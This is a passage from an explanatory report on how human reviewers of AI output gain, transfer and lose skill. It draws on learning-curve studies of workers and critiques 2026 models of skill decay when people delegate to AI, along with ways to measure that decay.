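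In a simple version of the model, doing a task at another stage increased a new worker's speed about 0.35 times as much as doing one at the same stage. If that held for reviewers, three bad letters of a different kind would teach them about as much as one of the same kind.

The ratio changes with experience, though. Each extra task at the same stage helped less than the one before, and after about 6,300 of them, further repetition was associated with slower work. Tasks at other stages kept helping until about 8,900. The model implies that a task at another stage was worth 0.72 times as much as one at the same stage for a worker who had done 5,000 of each, and about twice as much at 6,000 of each. Staats and Gino suggest that boredom eventually outweighs any gain in skill. Wright's curve can't reproduce this slowdown, because it never has more practice making anyone slower.

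Specialising worked better within a day. By her 100th task, a worker who had stayed at one stage was 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% for one who had split the day between four stages. Over 10,000 tasks, however, Staats and Gino calculate that a worker with varied experience would be 23% faster than one who had done them all at one stage. That figure is shaky because 10,000 tasks at one stage is more than three standard deviations above the average. In the simple version of the model, the gap is about 7%, before counting the time lost by switching.

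The first task after a switch took about 9% longer than usual. This penalty shrank with practice, from about 14% for someone who had never switched to about 5% after about 1,500 switches. The workers seem to have learned how to switch tasks, a skill that isn't specific to any one stage.

Three of the 17 stages were checks. In two, workers compared scans with the original documents, and in the third they compared applications with the bank's lending standards. But Staats and Gino measured only speed, partly because quality was high and barely varied. All the tasks also concerned home loans, so the results don't show how much experience with unrelated work helps.

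### Programmers and unfamiliar code

Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007), in *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, studied whether programmers, their groups and larger organisational units become more productive with experience. They used more than 14 years of records from the development of a telecommunications product. Experience with the same system helped individuals most. Experience with related systems played a larger role for groups and units, and experience with unrelated systems helped least at every level. A team of reviewers might therefore benefit if its members have checked different AI systems, even if each person does best on the system she knows.

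Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, studied 88 people who handled 5,711 software maintenance tasks. Specialising made people more productive and too much variety hindered learning, but a balance of specialisation and variety worked best.

An earlier and larger analysis, *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects* (Narayanan, 2007), covers 193 engineers at an Indian company who fixed 12,503 bugs in different modules (parts of a large program). Each time an engineer's time at the company doubled, the average time to fix a bug fell by about 7%. This is a learning curve of about 93%, much flatter than the 80% curve in the earlier examples.

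Engineers who had been at the company for 100 days slowed down by about 12% after encountering an unfamiliar module. The slowdown shrank with experience and disappeared after about 1,100 days. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that experienced engineers had a general debugging skill they could apply to unfamiliar code.

Narayanan measured how concentrated an engineer's experience was by squaring the share of their bugs in each module and adding the squares. Someone who has worked on only one module scores 1, and someone whose bugs are split equally among ten scores 0.1. Engineers were fastest at about 0.5, roughly the score of someone with 70% of their bugs in one module and 10% in each of three others. Other things equal, the model implies that they fixed bugs about 29% faster at that score than at 1 and 21% faster than at 0.1.

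Managers assigned the bugs and may have given varied work to the engineers they trusted most. The analysis partly corrects for this by comparing each engineer with their own record in other months. A bigger limitation for predicting how reviewers will do is that the engineers knew there was something to find, because someone had already reported each bug.

### Weighting past failures by similarity

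The simplest way to adapt Wright's curve is to replace the number of past cases with a weighted sum:

E = s1 + s2 + … + sn

Each s is the similarity of a past failure to the one the reviewer faces now, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same kind). E is her effective experience. If a beginner misses half of all failures and misses fall along an 80% curve, the predicted miss rate is

0.5 × (E + 1)^(−0.322)

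Adding 1 makes the formula give 50% for someone with no relevant experience. Here is what it predicts for a reviewer who has dealt with 100 failures:

| Similarity of her past failures to the next one | Effective experience | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The reviewer does fairly well even when the AI failures she has seen are only 0.3 similar to the next one, because most of the improvement on Wright's curve comes early. That early improvement also makes the forecast unreliable for new kinds of failure. Lowering the similarity from 0.8 to 0.3 adds about four percentage points to her miss rate, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0 adds 22. An employer probably can't measure similarity precisely enough to tell 0.05 from 0.

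### Similar work during a break

Similarity between tasks can also affect how fast people forget. *Countering forgetting through training and deployment* (Jaber, Kher and Davis, 2003) adds what Peltokorpi and Jaber call a job similarity index to the LFCM, so that similar tasks slow forgetting in the model.

A simple way to illustrate the idea, though not their formula, is to count only the dissimilar part of a break as time away. Suppose the contract reviewer, who has done 200 reviews, spends her four weeks away on other work. With D at 2,000 hours:

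| Similarity of the other work | Break counted as | Reviews' worth left | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 hours | 27 | 21 min |
| 0.5 | 80 hours | 53 | 17 min |
| 0.8 | 32 hours | 101 | 14 min |

For the insurance reviewer, the similar work is reading the sound letters that come between bad ones. Her employer would still have to find out how similar this is to catching a bad letter.

Similar work may not always protect a skill. Peltokorpi and Jaber note that both related and unrelated activities during a break can interfere with memory. For example, a reviewer who spends a month checking letters under another insurer's rules might keep applying those rules after returning.

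### A new model overnight

Even with a similarity index, the LFCM can't represent knowledge that suddenly goes out of date. Suppose that on Friday the 100 AI failures a reviewer has seen have a similarity of 0.8 to the system's current mistakes. The supplier replaces the model over the weekend, and on Monday the similarity is 0.3. Her effective experience drops from 80 failures to 30, and her predicted miss rate rises from 12% to 17%. If the new mistakes have nothing in common with the old ones, her predicted miss rate returns to 50%.

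This is obsolescence, the problem Lockheed had when experience with one aircraft carried over only partly to a later variant. At the 5% monthly loss used in the shipyard examples, her experience would take about 19 months to fall from 80 to 30.

Recovering could take much longer. She needs to see 50 failures of the new kind to bring her effective experience back to 80, which would take more than ten years at one bad letter every fifty working days. Her employer could plant 50 such errors in a few weeks, but only after finding out what the new model gets wrong. Fifty more examples of the old mistakes would add only 15 to her effective experience.

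The calculation has to be done separately for each kind of failure, because using an average similarity can greatly underestimate how many failures the reviewer misses. Suppose half of the new model's failures have a similarity of 0.8 to the old ones and half are completely new. The reviewer would miss 12% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 31% overall. Using the average similarity of 0.4 in the formula would predict only 15%.

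Obsolescence and forgetting can happen together. To include both, an analyst could multiply each past failure's similarity to current failures by the share of it that the reviewer still remembers. Testing the reviewer on the previous model's mistakes would help estimate that share.

Old experience can also mislead. Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering, points out that in a fast-changing field the solutions experienced people suggest may no longer work. The National Academies define negative transfer as any decline in learning or performance on a second task caused by having learned a first. If the old system usually got dates wrong and the new one gets amounts wrong, a reviewer who checks the dates first may do worse than a newcomer. The formula would need a negative similarity to represent that.

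### Separate curves for separate knowledge

A single similarity score doesn't show which part of the reviewer's knowledge has gone out of date. After a new model arrives, she still knows the insurance policies and how to check a letter against them, but may no longer know where the mistakes tend to be.

Kang and Hahn (2009), in *Learning and Forgetting Curves in Software Development*, used separate learning curves for different kinds of knowledge. They studied 556 projects at a Korean IT company and counted how often team members had previously worked in the same business area, with the same technology and with the same development methods. Labour costs were about 37% higher when a team had half as much experience with the technology, compared with 31% for methods and 14% for the business area. If reviewing is similar, how much a new AI model hurt reviewers' performance would depend heavily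 on which kind of knowledge it made obsolete.

They also estimated how fast each kind of knowledge faded. Only knowledge of methods showed a clear loss, at 1.9% per unit of time. The paper gives the unit as days, but the average gap between projects was about 24 units, which looks more like months. If the unit is months, teams kept about 79% of this knowledge after a year, a slower loss than most of the shipyard estimates. Like the pilots in earlier studies, the teams seemed to lose procedures more easily than other knowledge. But the study measured cost rather than mistakes, and larger projects may have both cost more and used less experienced people.

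### Why variety may help with new failures

The weighted formula treats practice on a different kind of case as a weaker form of practice on the same kind. Research suggests that variety can also help, because people who practise on varied examples often learn more slowly but do better on new cases. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes the main goal of training as preparing people for a real task afterwards. A reviewer's training score may therefore be a poor guide to how she will do when the system changes.

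Narayanan describes a 2003 experiment by Schilling and colleagues on people learning the board game Go. Some played only Go, some alternated it with Reversi (a similar board game), and others alternated it with computer Cribbage (an unrelated card game). The Reversi group improved most at Go. The Cribbage group did about as well as the Go-only group.

To fit these results, the weighted formula would have to give a game of Reversi more weight than a game of Go, and a game of Cribbage about the same weight as a game of Go. Similarity between the games can't alone explain those weights. Staats and Gino point out that the players were students who had never played before and had time to reflect between games. The bank clerks they studied had little time to reflect, and worked faster within a day when they specialised.

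Variety has limits in Narayanan's data too. Engineers whose experience was concentrated fixed bugs about 7% faster for each additional module they had worked on, while those whose experience was already spread out showed no clear benefit. Narayanan suggests starting new people on a few modules and adding occasional variety later, which seems a sensible way to introduce reviewers to different kinds of failure. Nembhard, who studied the car-radio inspectors, similarly warned in the UW–Madison article that people who rotate through half a dozen jobs return to the first one performing worse than when they left it, and never reach the level they could have sustained.

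Still, someone who reviews varied work may keep her general checking skill better than the models imply. Every failure, whatever the mistake, might teach her to check confident sentences against the policy. If a quarter of what each failure teaches is general, every past failure has a similarity of at least 0.25 to any new one. Her 100 past failures would then count as at least 25 even for a completely new kind of failure, and she would miss about 18% of failures of that kind instead of 50%.

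Laboratory research also shows that skills can be surprisingly specific. A change in the setting, the material or the required response can reduce how well they carry over. In the simulated life-support system, people misdiagnosed unfamiliar faults more than twice as often as practised ones.

### Evidence from people looking for defects

Few researchers have tested transfer on tasks where people must notice that something is wrong. In an Australian experiment, 192 students looked for defects in a software design document. Those with software industry experience did better, as did those with experience in the reviewing role. Training for the task made no clear difference. This fits the idea of a general checking skill, although students with industry experience may have differed from the rest in other ways.

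Experience may build less skill when people don't find out whether they were right. Jørgensen (2002) found that the most experienced software maintainers predicted maintenance problems no better than those with little or medium experience, and that a single-variable model was more accurate than they were. A lack of useful feedback may be an important reason for this. Counting the bad letters that the insurance reviewer unknowingly approved would therefore exaggerate her experience.

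Records from more than 200 open-source programmers suggest that people learn more from dealing with failures than from ordinary work. Programmers who had fixed more bugs went on to introduce fewer of their own, while experience writing code had no such benefit. This finding gives some support for giving bad letters more weight than sound ones, but it concerns making errors rather than catching other people's.

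None of these studies shows how much practice at catching one kind of AI failure helps with another. An employer could estimate this by training one group of reviewers on 60 examples of a single kind of mistake and a second group on 20 examples each of three kinds, with sound letters mixed in. Both groups, along with untrained reviewers, would then look for a fourth kind that none had seen. If the untrained reviewers missed 50% and the first group missed 20%, with similar false-alarm rates, then under the formula the first group's 60 examples would count as about 16 of the new kind, a similarity of 0.27. This assumes that misses follow an 80% curve, which the employer could check by giving another group practice on the fourth kind itself. Retesting everyone on old and new kinds six months later would show whether the general skill lasts longer than the specific one.

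## Forecasts of lost oversight skill made in 2026

No experiment has yet shown how fast human reviewers lose the skill to catch AI failures, but several groups published forecasts in 2026. Like the engineers' models, theirs assume that people gain skill with practice and lose it without practice. They also include the quality of the AI system, which affects how much practice people get.

### A forgetting rate from a single number

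Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a person by two numbers between 0 and 1: her capability, H, and the share of tasks she hands to AI, D. Her capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which happens only on tasks she still does herself and slows as she nears full capability. The learning rate is α, and ε is a small constant (0.01) that lets someone with no capability start learning again. The second term is forgetting, and if she delegates everything, she loses capability at the proportional rate β.

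Park and colleagues estimated β for four groups. The last column of the table recalculates each rate as −ln(1 − loss)/time.

| Group | Loss | Time | Fitted β | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 0.047 |
| Endoscopists using AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 0.020 |
| Drivers using GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month | 0.010 |
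| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 0.002 |

For the endoscopists, the rate is −ln(0.79)/12, or 0.02 per week. Each rate is calculated from a single reported loss, so it can't be used to test the shape of the forgetting curve. If 79% of a skill is left after 12 weeks, an exponential curve predicts that 36% will be left after a year, a straight line 9% and a power curve 69%.

The forecast depends as much on which group's rate is used as on which curve is used. At the pilots' rate, someone who delegated everything would keep 98% of her skill after a year. Park and colleagues attribute the roughly 25-fold difference between the pilots' and endoscopists' rates to people retaining some skills better than others, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month. Per month, the endoscopists' rate is about 43 times the pilots'.

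Some of the losses are doubtful too. The students scored 17% below classmates who had not used GPT-4, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. The 30% loss among GPS users comes from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which doesn't show how large the decline was.

The pilots' 38% is the share who failed a test of situational awareness, which doesn't show how far their average capability fell. Park and colleagues treat it as a 38% fall in that average, reasoning that nearly all the pilots could once have passed. If pilots used to average 80 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and 99% passed, the average would have to drop by only about 10 points, or 13%, for 38% to fail. The forgetting rate would then be less than a third of the published one.

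The calculation also leaves out the learning term, although the Polish endoscopists still did about half of their examinations without AI. Park and colleagues set α to 1 for these estimates. With that value in the full equation, endoscopists who started at full capability would lose about 4% before leveling off, instead of losing 21%.

### The school test scores

Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a rate to one time point leaves "zero degrees of freedom". They argue that the fit is valuable because one equation works in four very different settings. But each setting had its own adjustable rate, so any decay formula would have worked in all four. They also note that students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no loss. This supports the idea, shared by nearly every forgetting model, that practice preserves skill.

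The more serious test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, and treats internet use as a proxy for delegation. Across 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. Two other models fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 parameters. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the equation scores 521 and the other models score 547 and 541.

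The count of three parameters is misleading, though, because the equation also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries to reproduce the large differences between them. Those starting scores are taken from the data, and counting them as parameters would raise the equation's score to about 590, the worst of the three.

PISA also tests a new group of teenagers each time, so a falling average can't show that individual students forgot what they had learned. More than half of the fall came after 2018, in a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that the scores don't establish a cause. The fit is weak evidence about how schooling changed and almost no evidence about how fast a trained reviewer loses skill.

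### A collapse near 0.85

The paper's most alarming forecast is that human capability collapses once AI capability, K, passes about 0.85. This forecast depends on a second equation, in which people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. Average human capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90.

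The forecast estimates K by dividing AI benchmark scores by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and later models reached 0.94 to 0.96. The forecast therefore implies that people who use current AI are already past the threshold.

That simulation uses a learning rate of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, rather than any of the four fitted rates, and doesn't define how long a step is. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so they have little reason to delegate to a system much worse than that. A starting capability of 0.6 or 0.95 would probably have moved the threshold. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model.

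They also warn that the loss is practically irreversible, since climbing from zero to half capability without AI would take about 2,000 steps. That figure appears to be a mistake. Solving their equation with their own values gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as capability returns. The capability of someone who delegates everything falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in about the same time. Even 92 steps may be an overestimate, given how quickly people relearn old skills.

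Park and colleagues' main policy result is that requiring people to work without AI one day in five preserves 92% more capability when K is 0.9, but that is a rise from 0.16 to 0.31. Getting above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, requires two days in five.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan ask how skilled people must already be when an automated checker fails and they have to take over, given that new training takes time to help.

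They assume that a constant share of capability, q, survives each period, as in the shipyard model. If new training first counts after L periods, the team needs

starting capability = required capability / q^(L − 1)

Suppose people lose 10% of their capability each period, training takes four periods to take effect, and the job requires a capability of 1. A team that starts at 1 has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 at the next three decisions, so it falls short at all of them. To still have 1 at the third decision, it needs to start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372. Training already under way lowers this figure, and so does practice from checking by hand during the failure.

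Gan and Gan measure capability as squared d' (sensitivity) minus the squared d' of people without the specialist training. They use squares because the squared values for independent sources of evidence add up. Suppose the insurer wants its reviewer to catch at least 80% of bad letters throughout the four periods, with 5% false alarms. If an untrained person's squared d' is 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's illustration, the reviewer needs to start with a catch rate of about 89%. Our reviewer started at 90%, so she would just qualify.

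Over such a short time, the shape of the forgetting curve makes only a modest difference. With the same 10% initial loss, the team would need to start at 1.23 if forgetting followed a power curve and at 1.43 if it followed a straight line. If training took 13 periods to take effect, the team would need to start at 3.5 with exponential forgetting but only 1.5 with the power curve. With straight-line forgetting, the skill would be gone before the training helped.

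### A better checker and weaker people

Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for by weighing the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. Human skill adds less when the checker is better, so the organisation pays for less of it.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
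|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no specialist training would catch 12.6%, so the staff behind the best checker have little skill left.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, including a 15% loss per period and a 3% chance that a working checker fails in the next period, so the result isn't a forecast for any real workplace. The gap between 75.0% and 21.5% is also a poor measure of how fast people forget, because it compares organisations that have settled into different amounts of practice. Still, the mechanism seems plausible and doesn't require managers to be careless. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%, against 15.0% with the weakest).

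An organisation that wanted protection during failures could require people to catch at least half of all errors without the best checker. In the simulation, this raises costs by about 15%. Accepting more false alarms is a faster remedy. If the staff who catch 21.5% of errors raise their false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, they catch 50.6% with no extra skill.

### Measuring how much skill survives

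The most useful part of the paper for an employer is its method for measuring q instead of assuming a value. Reviewers check a mix of seeded errors and clean cases without the automated checker, and their results give their d' and hence their capability. They repeat the test later with different cases.

If reviewers had no practice or training between two tests, q is the later capability divided by the earlier one. If they did, the analyst runs a regression that predicts each score from the previous score and the recorded practice and training. The coefficient on the previous score estimates q, or qⁿ when the tests are n periods apart.

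In this regression, chance makes forgetting look faster than it is, because someone who scores high through luck will probably score lower on the next test. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using one half to correct for the noise in the other.

The bigger problem is the small number of cases. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms has a capability of 2.46. If she loses 15% of it in one period, her capability drops by 0.37 and her catch rate falls to about 45%. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures her capability with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice the loss. Most of that uncertainty comes from the clean cases. She should flag about five of them but could easily flag three or seven by chance, and each count gives a different d'.

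Measuring a change takes two such tests, which raises the standard error to about 1.1. Each test would need roughly 3,800 faulty and 3,800 clean cases for one period's loss to be twice the standard error. An employer could instead test about 40 reviewers on 100 faulty and 100 clean cases each, or wait longer. After ten periods without practice, the expected loss is about 2.0, which is just large enough to detect with a single pair of tests.

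Testing also gives people practice. The insurance reviewer would normally take about twenty years to see 100 bad letters, so the analyst would have to count a test with 100 seeded errors as training. Giving several hundred reviewers a few seeded errors each would change their skill much less.

The same tests can help reveal misplaced trust. If people and the checker contribute independent evidence, the square of their joint d' should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d' values. A lower joint d' may mean that people defer to the checker, but it could also mean that their evidence overlaps with the checker's.

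### A staggered rollout

Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams at different times, in random order, to find out whether it causes reviewers to lose skill. Researchers would test everyone's unaided skill beforehand, then record practice, training and reliance on the tool. At intervals, they would take the tool away and test people again. Some teams would have used the tool for months while others had not yet started, so the researchers could separate its effect from changes that affected everyone.

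The Polish colonoscopy study could not do this, because it compared one period with another. Repeated tests after different lengths of exposure would also show how the loss develops over time. A separately randomised training programme could show whether replacing the missing practice prevents the loss. If unaided skill held steady even though practice fell, the model would overestimate forgetting for that job.

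Eventually every team would have the tool, leaving no comparison group for skill losses that take years to appear. Researchers could make the last teams wait longer, if the employer agreed. The supplier might also change the AI system during the study, which would make it hard to tell whether reviewers had forgotten what they knew or their knowledge had become obsolete.

### Whether AI failures keep people in practice

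Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much to involve a worker in tasks that AI does better. Over one period, her skill s changes by

[φhπ(1 − π) − γ(1 − h)(1 − π)] × (K − s)

K is the AI's capability, π is the chance it fails, and h is how much of the work goes through the human reviewer. The constants φ and γ set how fast she learns and forgets.

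The reviewer learns most when the AI fails half the time, because she needs both useful output to learn from and failures that give her practice at taking over. At our insurer, where the AI fails one time in 2,000, she learns about a five-hundredth as much as that. With the values Singh and colleagues use in their examples (φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3), she would need to take part in 55% of the work to maintain her skill if the AI failed half the time, 86% if it failed one time in ten, and 99.9% at our insurer.

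The peak comes from the product π(1 − π), which Singh and colleagues chose as a simple way to represent the idea. They also find that firms may involve workers most when the AI is moderately reliable, but in their checks this result weakens or disappears if people learn only from using the AI or only from its failures.

In this model, a failure also means that the AI can't do the job and the worker knows she must do it herself. The insurance reviewer gets no such practice when she approves a bad letter without noticing the problem.

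In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, from the Tuck School of Business, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor discuss a model they built with James Siderius, in which AI of intermediate reliability is the most dangerous. People keep checking an AI that is predictably bad, and an almost perfect one gives them little to catch. When an AI is usually right but not almost perfect, people are tempted to pass on its work unchecked, and they gradually lose the skill to judge it.

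The two models may be compatible. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm decides how involved a worker is, while in Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor's model, workers decide how much effort to make. A worker who still reads every letter could learn a lot from occasional failures, while one who doesn't might learn nothing from them.

Shumsky also says that skill fades faster on complex tasks in their model, the opposite of what Tatel generally found for physical skills. Taylor advises employers to test whether staff can still detect errors, rather than checking only the quality of the output.

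### When people choose how much to delegate

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show that a collapse can come from people's choices rather than from forgetting itself. If someone always delegates the same share of her work, p, her skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ at 2, someone who delegates half of her work ends up at a third of full skill, wherever she started.

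The outcome changes if she delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her. Less practice makes her worse, which makes the AI look better, so she delegates more. Depending on where she started, she ends up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and complete delegation. If she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, the tipping point is delegating a third of her work. If both have a skill of 0.8, it is only 11%.

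An insurer would prevent this spiral in delegation by fixing which letters a person must check, but perhaps not a similar spiral in attention. If the system seems better than she is, a reviewer could read less carefully, get less practice, and then trust the system more.

Huang and Vishnoi chose their forgetting term to keep the mathematics manageable and did not fit the model to data from real people. The two outcomes also appear in most of the variations they tried. They propose estimating the forgetting rate by having people do randomly chosen tasks without AI, and they demonstrate the calculation on invented data with 50 tasks in each of four periods. The average error in these data rises from 0.090 to 0.102 between the first two periods. If each task were scored only as right or wrong, chance alone could easily produce a change several times as large.

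### Assumptions from data and from convenience

Only Park and colleagues fitted any of their rates to data. The other papers cite evidence that unaided performance can decline, but none uses it to choose a forgetting curve.

| Model | Taken from data | Chosen for convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Four reported losses; PISA scores and internet use | Exponential forgetting; the simulation's rates and starting skill |
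| Gan and Gan | General evidence that unused skills fade | Constant survival share; every number in the simulation |
| Singh and colleagues | General evidence that AI use can weaken skill | Learning that peaks when AI fails half the time; loss that depends on the gap between worker and AI |
| Huang and Vishnoi | General evidence that AI use can help now and hurt later | The forms of learning and forgetting; all the parameters |

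One of these choices leads to opposite forecasts about who is most at risk. Suppose an expert has a skill of 0.8, a beginner has 0.4 and the AI has 0.9, and neither person checks anything for one period. If both lose 10% of their skill, as in Gan and Gan's reserve example, the expert loses 0.08 and the beginner 0.04. In Singh and colleagues' model, with γ at 0.3 and an AI that rarely fails, the expert loses 0.03, the beginner loses 0.15, and workers who are better than the AI lose nothing.

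An employer with enough reviewers could test whether experts and beginners lose skill at different rates by giving both groups the same seeded errors before and after several months without review work. The results would also help the employer decide whom to retrain first.
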